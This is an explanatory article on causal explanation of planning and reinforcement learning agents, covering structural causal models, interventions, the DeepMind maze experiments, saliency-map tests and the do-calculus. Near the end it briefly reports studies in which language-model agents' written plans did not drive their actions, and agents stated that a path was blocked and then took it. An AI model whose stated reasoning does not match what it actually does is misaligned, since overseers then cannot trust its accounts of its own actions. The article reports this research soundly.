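# Explaining the decisions of planners and reinforcement learning agents by causal intervention

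## Causal models and decision-making agents

The causal explanation of agent behaviour is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies why an artificial agent acted as it did. The agent may be a robot, a program that schedules deliveries, or a neural network trained to play a game. These agents come from the neighbouring fields of automated planning and reinforcement learning. Researchers build a model of causes and effects, change one part of the model or of the real system, and check whether the agent's action changes too. The mathematics comes largely from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who worked out in the 1990s how to calculate the effects of deliberate changes.

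A robot carrying parcels through an office building reaches a junction. It can turn right, up a short steep ramp to the customer, or left, along a longer corridor with a charging dock. It turns left, and someone asks why. One explanation is that the battery was low, the ramp drains it, and the dock is to the left. These are claims about the world. A second explanation is the rule the robot uses to choose its turns, perhaps "left whenever the battery is low". This explanation can be true even if the rule is a bad one and the ramp is harmless. A third is the mechanism that carries out the rule, such as a search program that discarded the right-hand branch, or activity inside a neural network that raised the score for "left". All three explanations can be correct at once, but they need different evidence, because testing which rule the robot follows does not show whether the ramp drains the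 battery.

Research on planning software makes a similar division. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, separate explanations of the planning algorithm from explanations of the problem it was solving and the plan it produced. They say that end users mostly want explanations of the problem, while people debugging the software need explanations of the algorithm. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, argue that "Because it got me closer to the goal" explains nothing, since the person asking wants knowledge that they lack and believe the system has.

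### Planners, policies and learning

A planner is a program that computes a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, from an explicit model of the world and a goal. In the notation of Chakraborti and colleagues, the model has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function δ: A × S → S × ℝ, which gives the next state and the cost for each action in each state. A plan is a list of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that leads from the initial state to the goal. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

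Policies matter when actions can fail, a case usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey first published in 1999, illustrates MDPs with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and whose attempts to move fail one time in ten. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the next state. Whether this assumption holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the robot's battery matters and the state omits it, the modeller can add it. Classical planning is the special case with a known starting state, fully predictable actions and a goal to reach, where a fixed list of actions does as well as any policy.

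Suppose that when the parcel robot's battery is high, a right turn always takes it to the customer in one step. When the battery is low, a right turn does so with probability 0.6, and otherwise the robot stops on the ramp permanently. A left turn always takes the robot to the dock, from which it reaches the customer in one more step. The robot receives a reward of 10 for a delivery and no other reward. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ = 0.9.

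The value of a state, as Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define it, is the expected return from that state onwards, and it depends on the policy. (One of their own examples is a can-collecting robot that also decides by whether its battery is high or low.) Under the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

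The value of a state is the average, under the best action, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The dock has value 10, because the next step delivers the parcel. Turning left at the junction is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Turning right is worth 10 with a high battery and 0.6 × 10 = 6 with a low one. The best policy is to turn right when the battery is high and left when it is low.

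A planner can compute this sum because it has the probabilities and rewards. A reinforcement learning agent lacks them, so it uses trial and error, or records of other agents' behaviour, to search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes planning from learning by whether the agent has the dynamics of its environment in advance. The difference affects explanation because a planner has a model that one can inspect and query, whereas many reinforcement learning methods are "model-free" and produce a policy without an explicit model of the world.

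An MDP encodes some causal knowledge, since it specifies the effects of each action, but it does not represent what causes the actions. Boutilier and colleagues point out that P(s′ | s, a) is not a true conditional probability, because the model contains no probability for the action itself. Explaining why a robot turned left requires a model that includes the causes of the turn.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

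A structural causal model, or SCM, is such a model. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues take from Pearl it has four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables V that the model is about;
- one function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes in V and from some of the background variables;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables.

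All the chance in the model sits in U. Once the background variables have values, the functions fix everything else.

The parcel robot needs four variables: the battery B, a warning lamp L on its casing, the turn T, and Y, which is 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not. The background variables are U_B, the charge left over from the last shift, which is low with probability 0.3, and U_Y, which is 1 with probability 0.6 and stands for whatever lets a weak battery survive the ramp on a given day. The equations are:

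- B ← U_B
- L ← on if B is low, otherwise off
- T ← left if B is low, otherwise right
- Y ← 0 if T is right, B is low and U_Y = 0; otherwise 1

The arrows in a causal model show the direction of causation, which an ordinary equation does not. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, remarks that a few decades ago scientists had no way to write down the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain. An algebraic equation relating the two can be read in either direction.

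The causal graph of an SCM has a node for each variable in V and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows are B → L, B → T, B → Y and T → Y. The battery is a confounder of the turn and the delivery because it affects both, and it would make them vary together even if the turn had no effect on the delivery. Each missing arrow is an assumption that one variable does not directly affect another. For example, by leaving out an arrow from L to T, the modeller assumes that the lamp does not directly affect the turn. The graph contains much less information than the equations, since a robot that turned right on a low battery would have the same graph.

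An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x by replacing X's equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. Under do(T = right), the third equation becomes T ← right, and the arrow from B to T disappears. The parcel then fails to arrive only if the battery is low and the climb up the ramp fails, which has probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. So P(Y = 1 | do(T = right)) = 0.88.

The same operation has a form in probabilities. Before the intervention, the joint distribution of the four variables is a product with one factor for each:

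P(b, l, t, y) = P(b) P(l | b) P(t | b) P(y | t, b)

The intervention deletes the factor P(t | b) and puts "right" for t in the rest.

If someone switches the warning lamp on by hand, written do(L = on), the equations for B and T do not change. The robot still turns left with probability 0.3, even though every robot whose lamp lit up by itself turns left. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1994) makes the same point with a barometer. Observing a low reading and pushing the needle down to it have very different implications for whether a storm is coming, but ordinary conditional probability treats them alike.

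An intervention can also replace a variable's equation with a new rule instead of a constant. Bareinboim and colleagues model an invented inventory problem with equations for each day's stock, order and profit. The manager's orders depend on the stock and on an operator error that also appears in the profit equation, and the expected profit is 0.1 a day. When they replace the order equation with a rule that depends only on the stock, the expected profit rises to 0.82 a day. Adopting a policy is thus an intervention on an SCM, so the same framework can represent both the agent and its environment.

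### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). Questions of all three kinds about the robot and the ramp can be worded almost identically and still have different answers.

| Kind | Question about the robot | In symbols | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | When the robot turns right, how often does the parcel arrive? | P(Y = 1 ∣ T = right) | 1 |
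| Intervention | If we make the robot turn right, how often will the parcel arrive? | P(Y = 1 ∣ do(T = right)) | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual | Today the robot turned left and the parcel arrived. Would it have arrived had the robot turned right? | P(Y_{T=right} = 1 ∣ T = left, Y = 1) | 0.6 |

The first answer is 1 because, without intervention, the robot takes the ramp only when its battery is high. The intervention makes it take the ramp when its battery is low as well. The counterfactual concerns one particular trip, on which the robot turned left, so its battery must have been low. We keep that fact and replace the equation for T, and the outcome then depends only on U_Y. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes this procedure as conditioning first and intervening second.

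Each level requires a more detailed model than the one below. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, association needs only a joint probability distribution, intervention needs a graph whose arrows are causal, and counterfactuals need the underlying equations. Pearl stresses that a question at one level can be answered only with information from that level or a higher one. No amount of observational data can answer a question about intervention on its own. Combined with a causal graph, the data sometimes can, and Pearl's do-calculus is used to determine when. Experiments cannot answer questions about what would have happened instead, because nobody can go back and observe the patients who received a drug without it. In the robot's case, an experiment confined to low batteries would also give 0.6, but only because a trip along the corridor gives no information about the ramp.

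"Does a low battery make the robot turn left?" is a question about intervention. "Why did it turn left just now?" is about a single occasion, and Pearl places such why-questions at the counterfactual level. Defining which events count as actual causes of an outcome requires further definitions. An experimenter can store the random numbers behind a software agent's run and replay it with one thing changed, which is impossible with a patient.

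### The agent and its environment as one graph

The four-variable model covers one decision. For an agent that goes on acting, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a report from the company DeepMind, write the whole exchange between agent and environment as an SCM. At each time step t there is a state of the world w, an observation o, a memory state m and an action a:

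- wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)
- oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)
- mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)
- aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

Here ω is the random seed, the single background variable that is the source of all randomness in the run. The world produces an observation, which updates the memory. The memory determines the action, which helps determine the next state of the world. The graph has no loops, even though this cycle repeats, because every arrow points to the same time step or a later one.

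For the robot, w includes its position and battery charge, o is the reading on its battery gauge, m is what it has stored about the charge and the destination, and a is the turn. In this graph, w affects a only through o and m. If an engineer drains the battery while holding the gauge at "full", the robot turns right. If the battery is full but the gauge is stuck at "low", it turns left. The effects an intervention can reveal depend on which variables the modeller includes. The smaller model, where T depends directly on B, omits the gauge, so it cannot distinguish these cases, and an analyst who used it would attribute the gauge's effect to the battery.

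The different readings of "why did the robot turn left?" correspond to parts of this model. A question about the world concerns the functions W and O. A question about the decision rule concerns how M and A together turn observations into actions, which one can study from outside by changing what the agent observes. A question about the machinery concerns the inside of M and A, where a single mₜ may stand for thousands of numbers in a neural network. Déletang and colleagues restrict their experiments to the environment and the agent's behaviour, but note that one can also intervene directly on the internal state.

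### Where the subject came from

The idea of replacing an equation is older than Pearl's work. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and to Robert Strotz and Herman Wold in 1960. They trace a parallel line in statistics to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on experiments. Pearl combined the idea with causal graphs and gave it a general notation, do(X = x), which he and Moisés Goldszmidt used in a 1992 paper.

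Research on causal models has considered planning from the start. Pearl opens his 1994 paper by objecting that standard probability theory cannot represent actions. He also criticizes the common assumption in planning programs that an action changes one fact and leaves all others unchanged, because it ignores the chains of events that an action sets off. He instead describes the world as a set of separate mechanisms, and a simple action overrides exactly one of them.

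Research under the name "explainable planning" dates from about 2017, when Fox and colleagues published a roadmap for it. The US defence research agency DARPA had just begun a large programme on explainable AI, aimed mainly at neural networks. Fox and colleagues argued that planners' decisions were easier to explain because planners use explicit models that people can also read. According to *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), the field's first workshop at ICAPS, the main planning conference, was held in 2018.

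Causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents came slightly later. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) surveyed earlier methods for explaining MDP policies. They found methods that identified relevant state variables or split the reward into parts, but none that used a causal model. They built a causal model for an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, drawing the graph by hand and fitting the equations to data from the agent's training.

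## Why watching an agent is not enough

An observer can infer the parcel robot's turn from its warning lamp, but the lamp does not explain the turn, because switching it on by hand does not change where the robot goes. Philosophers of science have noted the same difference between inferring an event and explaining it, and their standard example is a flagpole.

### The flagpole and its shadow

The most influential theory of explanation in the mid-twentieth century was the philosopher Carl Hempel's "deductive-nomological" model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the model treats an explanation as a valid argument that has true premises and needs at least one law of nature to reach its conclusion. Hempel thought such an argument gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected.

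When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long. Because light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is s = h / tan(a), where h is the height of the pole and a is the angle of the sun. This derivation meets Hempel's conditions and looks like a good explanation of the shadow. But the same law also gives h = s × tan(a), so one can derive the height of the pole from the shadow and the sun just as validly, and nobody thinks that the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 10 metres long. Wieland and Weber, who use these numbers, say that the example seems to go back to a suggestion Sylvain Bromberger made to Hempel.

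Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, added a case in which the premises are irrelevant to the outcome. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so John Jones will not become pregnant. The conclusion follows, but the pills are not why he won't become pregnant. Salmon argued that explaining an outcome means citing its causes, so the shadow cannot explain the pole that causes it.

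That diagnosis depends on an account of causation. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, uses a simple one: X causes Y if it is possible to intervene on X, and Y would change under some such intervention. Shortening a flagpole changes its shadow, but changing the shadow by blocking the sunlight leaves the pole's height the same. On this view, an explanation answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The height of the pole and the angle of the sun explain the shadow's length because they determine how long it would be if the pole were 5 metres high or the sun lower. The pills do not explain why John Jones is not pregnant, because he would not become pregnant without them either. Woodward (2000) describes explanatory relationships as those that someone could in principle use for manipulation and control. The qualification "in principle" is needed because the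 account also has to cover causes that nobody is able to manipulate.

Pearl defines an intervention as the replacement of one equation in a model. Woodward instead puts conditions on the event I that changes X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four:

- I is the only cause of X, so it overrides whatever normally determines X;
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X;
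- nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X;
- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

A drug trial without a placebo can violate the second condition, because being given a pill may help patients recover even if the drug does nothing. An experimenter who moves a reward in an agent's maze violates the last condition if the move also changes the floor's colour and the agent responds to colour.

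Critics object that this definition is circular because every item on the list uses the word "cause", so it cannot help anyone who does not already know what causing is. Woodward agrees that intervention is a causal notion, and he does not claim to reduce causation to something else. But he replies that the conditions concern how I relates to X and to Y, and none of them depends on whether X causes Y. An experimenter can therefore check that a manipulation qualifies without assuming that X causes Y, then find out by seeing whether Y changes. If that were impossible, it would be hard to see how experiments could teach anyone about causes. This reply will not satisfy a philosopher who wants to know what causation consists in, but it seems sufficient for work on software agents, where the experimenter knows exactly which line of the maze file has changed and has assumed nothing about how the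 agent will respond.

Woodward also points out that people get the direction right in the flagpole case without touching the pole. The angle of the sun changes over the day, independently of the height of the pole, and this changes the length of the shadow. The height stays the same, so, provided that nothing relevant has been left out, the shadow does not cause the height. Here watching is enough, because the sun's movement is in effect an experiment. Elliott and Lange, in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, reply by supposing that someone blows up flagpoles in the course of a day, so that by coincidence the heights of the poles we observe are correlated with the angle of the sun. The angle then no longer varies independently of the height, but poles still cause shadows. Elliott and Lange conclude that such statistical patterns may be excellent evidence of causal direction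 but do not constitute it.

Whether an observer can learn what drives an agent depends on how the environment happens to vary. If two features always change together, recordings of the agent cannot show which one it responds to.

### Two agents in a maze

Déletang and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of this with artificial agents. They ran six experiments in small grid worlds, using agents that were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The analyst cannot see the training or the inside of the network, but can use a simulator to rewind a run, change something and let the agent continue.

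One of these worlds is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the foot of the T and has to reach a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. The floor is either grass or sand. In the mazes that the analyst watches, the pill is always on the left when the floor is sand and on the right when it is grass. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A on only these two mazes, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

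They then picked one of the two mazes at random, decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end, and recorded where the agent finished. In another test, they changed the floor instead. They based their estimates on 1,000 runs. In the table, R is the position of the pill, F is the floor, and T is the end the agent reached.

| Quantity | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| P(T = left ∣ R = left) | 0.996 | 0.996 |
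| P(T = right ∣ R = right) | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| P(T = left ∣ do(R = left)) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| P(T = right ∣ do(R = right)) | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| P(T = left ∣ do(F = grass)) | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| P(T = right ∣ do(F = sand)) | 0.987 | 0.497 |

To someone who only watches, the agents are practically indistinguishable. When the experimenters place the pill themselves, agent B still finds it and agent A finds it about half the time. Agent A goes where the floor points, and once the pill moves independently, the floor points to it in only half of the runs. Setting the floor has the opposite result. It almost completely determines where agent A goes, while agent B, which follows the pill, ends up on either side equally often. (By the description of the training, agent A should go left on sand, but the published figures have it going left on grass. One of the two has its labels the wrong way round, which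 does not affect the comparison.)

The recurring 0.996 probably represents success in every run. Déletang and colleagues start each estimate from a flat prior, so with two possible outcomes, k successes in n runs give an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the 1,000 runs divide evenly among the four combinations of floor and pill, 250 successes in 250 runs give 251/252, or 0.996. They calculate the interventional figures with Pearl's adjustment formula, which needs runs from all four combinations, but recordings of the undisturbed mazes contain only two.

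The explanation "It turned left because the pill was on the left" fits nearly every undisturbed run of agent A, but it is false. The experiment supports the claim that, in mazes of this kind, the agent's decision rule depends on the floor and hardly at all on the pill. It doesn't show how the network computes the turn. Pearl's point that observation alone cannot answer questions about intervention applies well beyond this maze. It holds in almost all causal models, according to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues cite. They conclude that passively observing another agent may not be enough to support claims about its policy or how well that policy performs.

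### Memory, imitation and other tests

A second maze tests where an agent keeps information. The agent walks up a wide corridor and can see only one tile in each direction. A patch of grass or sand at the start indicates whether the reward is at the left or right end of the crossbar, and the patch is out of sight long before the agent has to turn. An agent that turns correctly might have stored the cue in its network, or in its own position, by walking to the left wall after grass or the right wall after sand and then following that wall.

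Déletang and colleagues compared an agent whose network has a memory layer with one whose network has none. When undisturbed, both agents reached the correct end in at least 97% of runs and walked along the matching wall. They then pushed each agent across to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The agent with the memory layer still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, whichever cue it had seen. The agent without one did so with probability 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand.

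The second agent's network has nowhere to store a memory, so its lack of internal memory was clear without the push. Because the right answer was already known, the experiment was a useful check on the method, which gave that answer. The same push would be informative about an agent of unknown design, or one that has a memory layer but does not use it.

In another experiment the question is which of two agents causes the other's behaviour. A blue and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One of them, the leader, chooses at random, and the other copies it with occasional errors. Timing is no help, because the steps are simultaneous. Statistics are no help either. If B and R are the steps of the blue and the red agent, then

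P(B, R) = P(B) P(R | B) = P(R) P(B | R)

The middle expression describes a world in which blue leads, and the right expression describes one in which red leads. Both fit any set of recordings equally well, so an analyst who starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 will still give each 0.5 after watching a million steps.

Now the analyst forces the red agent to step left. If blue is the leader, it ignores this and steps left with probability 0.5. If red is the leader, blue copies it and steps left with probability 1 − m, where m is the rate at which the copier fails to match. The forced step has no probability of its own in the calculation, since neither agent chose it. With equal prior probabilities, which cancel, Bayes' rule gives:

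- if blue steps left: P(blue leads) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1 − m)
- if blue steps right: P(blue leads) = 0.5 / (0.5 + m)

For m = 0.1, these come to 0.357 and 0.833. Déletang and colleagues report 0.361 and 0.823, estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. They describe the imitator as sampling a random action 10% of the time. If it sampled evenly from left and right, half of those actions would match by chance, so m would be 0.05 and the results would be 0.345 and 0.909. The published numbers therefore fit an imitator that mismatches about 10% of the time.

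A mismatch is strong evidence that blue leads, because a copier rarely deviates, while a match is weaker evidence that red leads, because an independent blue agent would match half the time anyway. Repeated matches give stronger evidence. With m = 0.1, five independent pushes that all produced matches would lower the probability that blue leads to about 0.05.

The key-and-door experiment follows an effect along a path. A reward lies behind a door that is open in some runs and closed in others, and a key lies in the room. One agent, trained with both kinds of door, always takes the key when the door is closed and about half the time (0.513) when it is open. The other, trained only with closed doors, takes the key regardless. To measure how far the door affects the reward by way of the key, Déletang and colleagues combine two interventions:

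f(d) = Σₖ P(reward | do(key = k)) P(key = k | do(door = d))

The difference between f(closed) and f(open) is 0.234 for the agent that takes the door into account and 0.001 for the other. These numbers isolate one route and do not predict performance. The first agent collects the reward in 99.5% of runs with an open door, but its f(open) is only 0.744 because f(open) describes an agent that takes the key as rarely as this one does at open doors while facing a mixture of open and closed doors.

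Observation alone would have answered part of this question. Because the environment sets the door at random, recordings would be enough to show that a closed door makes the first agent take the key more often. But they would be misleading about how the key affects the reward. In undisturbed runs, this agent collects the reward about as often without the key (0.989) as with it (0.974), because it leaves the key behind only when the door is open. When the experimenters decide whether it gets the key, it collects the reward at a rate of 0.497 without the key and 0.979 with it.

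The two remaining experiments deal with generalization and with a single past run. Woodward's notion of invariance helps with the first. A causal generalization is invariant over the range of interventions under which it holds. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) gives the example of Hooke's law, which describes the force of a spring until the spring is stretched too far. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent with rewards anywhere in a square room and another with rewards only in the southern quarter. Both agents look competent when tested in the south (0.988 and 0.965). When the experimenters move the reward around the room, the first agent stays above 0.98 everywhere, while the second falls to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. The generalization "it goes to wherever the reward is" therefore holds for the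 second agent only over a limited range of reward positions.

In the last case, the analyst has one recording and no access to the agent. The agent went through the right-hand gate and took a red pill, although a green one was available. The analyst wants to know whether it would have taken red if the left-hand gate had been open. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to seek red and another to seek green, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either kind. Given the recording, the probability that it is a red-seeker is 0.996. Red-seekers take red with about the same probability, so the probability that it would have taken red is 0.992. This result depends entirely on the assumed population. Déletang and colleagues say that an analyst without a suitable reference class cannot make meaningful counterfactual claims about such an agent.

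### Testing explanations drawn from saliency maps

The grid worlds are small, and the experimenters built each confusion into them on purpose. Research on Atari games shows that the problem also arises in published explanations. Many of these rely on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence a network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three had further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver, mistaken it for an enemy and shot at it.

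Making a saliency map already involves an intervention, but on pixels, whereas the explanations are about balls, bricks and enemies. The software may blur, recolour or mask a patch of the image and measure how much the network's output changes. The game would never draw a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may have little to do with normal play. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and let the game draw the new screen as usual. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set the state directly. Even then, the change has to be narrow. They borrow the term "fat-hand" for interventions that unintentionally alter other relevant things, which Woodward's fourth condition is meant to exclude.

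Atrey and colleagues ran their first test on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Trained agents are often said to learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and saliency maps are bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the experimenters shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it became fainter when they moved the bricks to the left and stronger when they moved them to the right, and the original pattern did not return when they moved the ball and paddle as well. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, so the map is not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The test can't rule out that it does, because it measured saliency and not where the ball went.

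A second test measured behaviour in Amidar, a maze game in which the agent has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Saliency maps for this game often highlight the score display as strongly as the agent's own figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers at intervals, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward over the first 1,000 time steps fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. Across the experiments, the change in saliency correlated only weakly with the change in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27). The displayed score therefore influenced how the agent played, but the maps gave little indication of how much a particular change would reduce its reward.

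The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach, which would suggest that the agent has learned to watch for nearby danger. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak and differed in sign between enemies, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12. When the experimenters moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04, so the pattern the saliency maps had seemed to show was absent. Atrey and colleagues point out that in this case the recordings alone would have cast doubt on the hypothesis.

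They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their evidence shows that a map can look convincing and still fail as soon as someone moves the object it highlights. It comes from only one type of agent on two deterministic games, so it does not show that every map is misleading.

### Changing the environment in newer work

Later researchers have made such changes on a larger scale. *HackAtari* (2024) provides 50 variations on 16 Atari games for testing trained agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used variations of this kind to test agents on simplified versions of their training tasks. The agents' performance fell sharply across several algorithms and network designs, while humans did not show the same drops. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts,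 meaning features that correlated with success in training and that the agents used in place of the intended ones. Agent A's use of the floor is one example. A fall in the score shows that the policy depended on something the variation changed, but to identify it, the experimenter needs variations that change one thing at a time.

The same approach works on agents built from language models, many of which write down a plan, a memory or a list of constraints before they act. This text is not necessarily the reason for the action. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) tests whether it is by changing the decisive entry and checking whether the agent switches to the action that the new entry calls for. Whether actions depended on the particular entry was informative about what controlled them, but the format of the written rationale alone was not. The paper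 specifies that "causal" refers to changes that the experimenter makes to prompts and recorded state, and does not imply that the written text identifies a mechanism inside the model.

An agent can also have the relevant information and not act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a grid world correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. The paper's tests on activations likewise found that information researchers can read out of a network need not control what the network does.

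### Choosing what to change

All of these experiments begin with a guess. Someone has to suspect that the floor matters before they think to change it. If agent A had relied on something less visible, such as a slight difference in corridor length, moving the pill would still have shown that the pill did not guide it, but would not have shown what did. Similarly, agent B's results rule out the floor as a major influence in this maze, but they don't rule out features that weren't tested.

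Woodward's account does not remove this difficulty, because it explains how to test a variable, not how to choose one. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) uses the choice of variables to object to the account itself. A more detailed description always answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, so the account seems to imply that the most detailed explanation is always the best. For an agent, that would mean explaining a turn by thousands of individual activations rather than by the floor.

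One response, which Woodward has developed, is that a coarse variable can make finer ones irrelevant. If agent A turns the same way on every shade and texture of grass, once we know that the floor is grass, more detail about its pixels doesn't help explain the turn. An analyst can test this by varying the pixels while keeping the floor recognizably grass. Déletang and colleagues see coarse variables as an advantage because people propose the hypotheses, so they can understand the resulting explanations and choose how detailed to make them.

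The method is labour-intensive, and Déletang and colleagues call finding the right hypotheses and experiments its main challenge. They could see the confounder in the grass-and-sand maze at a glance, but they do not expect that to work in general. They say it is unclear how to scale up the search for hypotheses through automation. They also give no confidence intervals, which would matter more when an analyst is estimating the probability of a rare failure.

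## What the do-calculus adds

We used the model's equations to calculate the probability of 0.88 that a parcel arrives when we make the robot turn right. An analyst rarely has the equations, and more often has a causal graph, drawn from general knowledge of the system, and a log of what happened while nobody intervened. The do-calculus is a set of three rules for working out the effect of an intervention from the graph and the log. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, proves that each rule is valid. Each rule permits one kind of rewriting if the graph passes a test called d-separation, and the aim is to reach an expression that no longer contains a "do".

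### Reading independence from a graph

A path between two variables is any series of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path makes its two ends vary together depends on the variables along it and on which of them we know. There are three patterns:

- Chain, A → M → C. The robot's charge affects its gauge, and the gauge affects its turn. Charge and turn vary together, but among trips with the same gauge reading, the charge says nothing more about the turn. Knowing M blocks the path.
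- Fork, A ← M → C. The battery affects both the warning lamp and the turn. Lamp and turn vary together, but not among trips with the same battery level. Again, knowing M blocks the path.
- Collider, A → M ← C. Delivery depends on the battery and on U_Y, the day's luck on the ramp. Battery and luck are independent, so the path is blocked to begin with, and knowing M opens it. Suppose we send the robot up the ramp and the parcel arrives. If the battery was low, U_Y must have been 1. If it was high, U_Y was 1 with probability 0.6, as on any other day.

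Knowing an effect of the collider also opens the path. In general, a set of variables Z blocks a path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no effects in Z. Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them, and X and Y are then independent given Z. Analysts can easily condition on a collider without noticing. One who keeps only the logs of successful runs has conditioned on success, and may find a relation between two independent causes of it.

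### The three rules

Let X, Y, Z and W be separate sets of variables, where X and W may be empty. Each rule applies d-separation to a copy of the graph with some arrows deleted.

- Rule 1 drops an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X.
- Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
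- Rule 3 drops an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X and then the arrows into those members of Z that have no directed path to W.

The parcel robot provides a simple example of each rule. By Rule 1, P(t | b, l) = P(t | b), because someone who knows the battery level learns nothing about the turn from the lamp. By Rule 3, P(t | do(l)) = P(t), because the lamp is connected to nothing once the arrow into it is deleted.

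Rule 2 gives the condition under which we can replace an intervention with an observation. We delete the arrows out of the turn, T, which leaves only "back-door" paths, those that begin with an arrow into T, and check that the variables we condition on block them. Here the only such path is T ← B → Y, and conditioning on the battery level, B, blocks it. Hence P(y | do(t), b) = P(y | t, b), which means that among trips with the same battery level, deliveries follow an observed right turn as often as they would follow a forced one.

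The exception in Rule 3 exists because we observe W. If Z affects W, setting Z changes what we can infer from W about W's other causes.

Huang and Valtorta point out in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012, first presented in 2006) that Rule 1 is redundant. Whenever its condition holds, one can turn the observation into an action by Rule 2 and then delete the action by Rule 3.

### Deriving the adjustment formula

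Suppose that we want the effect of X on Y and have recorded a set of variables Z. Z meets the back-door criterion if X affects nothing in Z and if Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y. The derivation then takes three lines:

- P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)), by ordinary probability, which splits the cases by the value of Z;
- = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | do(x)), by Rule 2, because Z blocks the back-door paths;
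- = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), by Rule 3, because X does not affect Z.

The last line is the adjustment formula. It differs from ordinary conditioning, P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), only in that it weights each value of Z by how common it is overall, rather than how common it is among cases where X = x occurred without intervention. The parcel robot turns right only when its battery is high, so conditioning puts all the weight on high-battery trips and gives 1. Adjustment weights high and low battery by 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

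### Combinations that never occur

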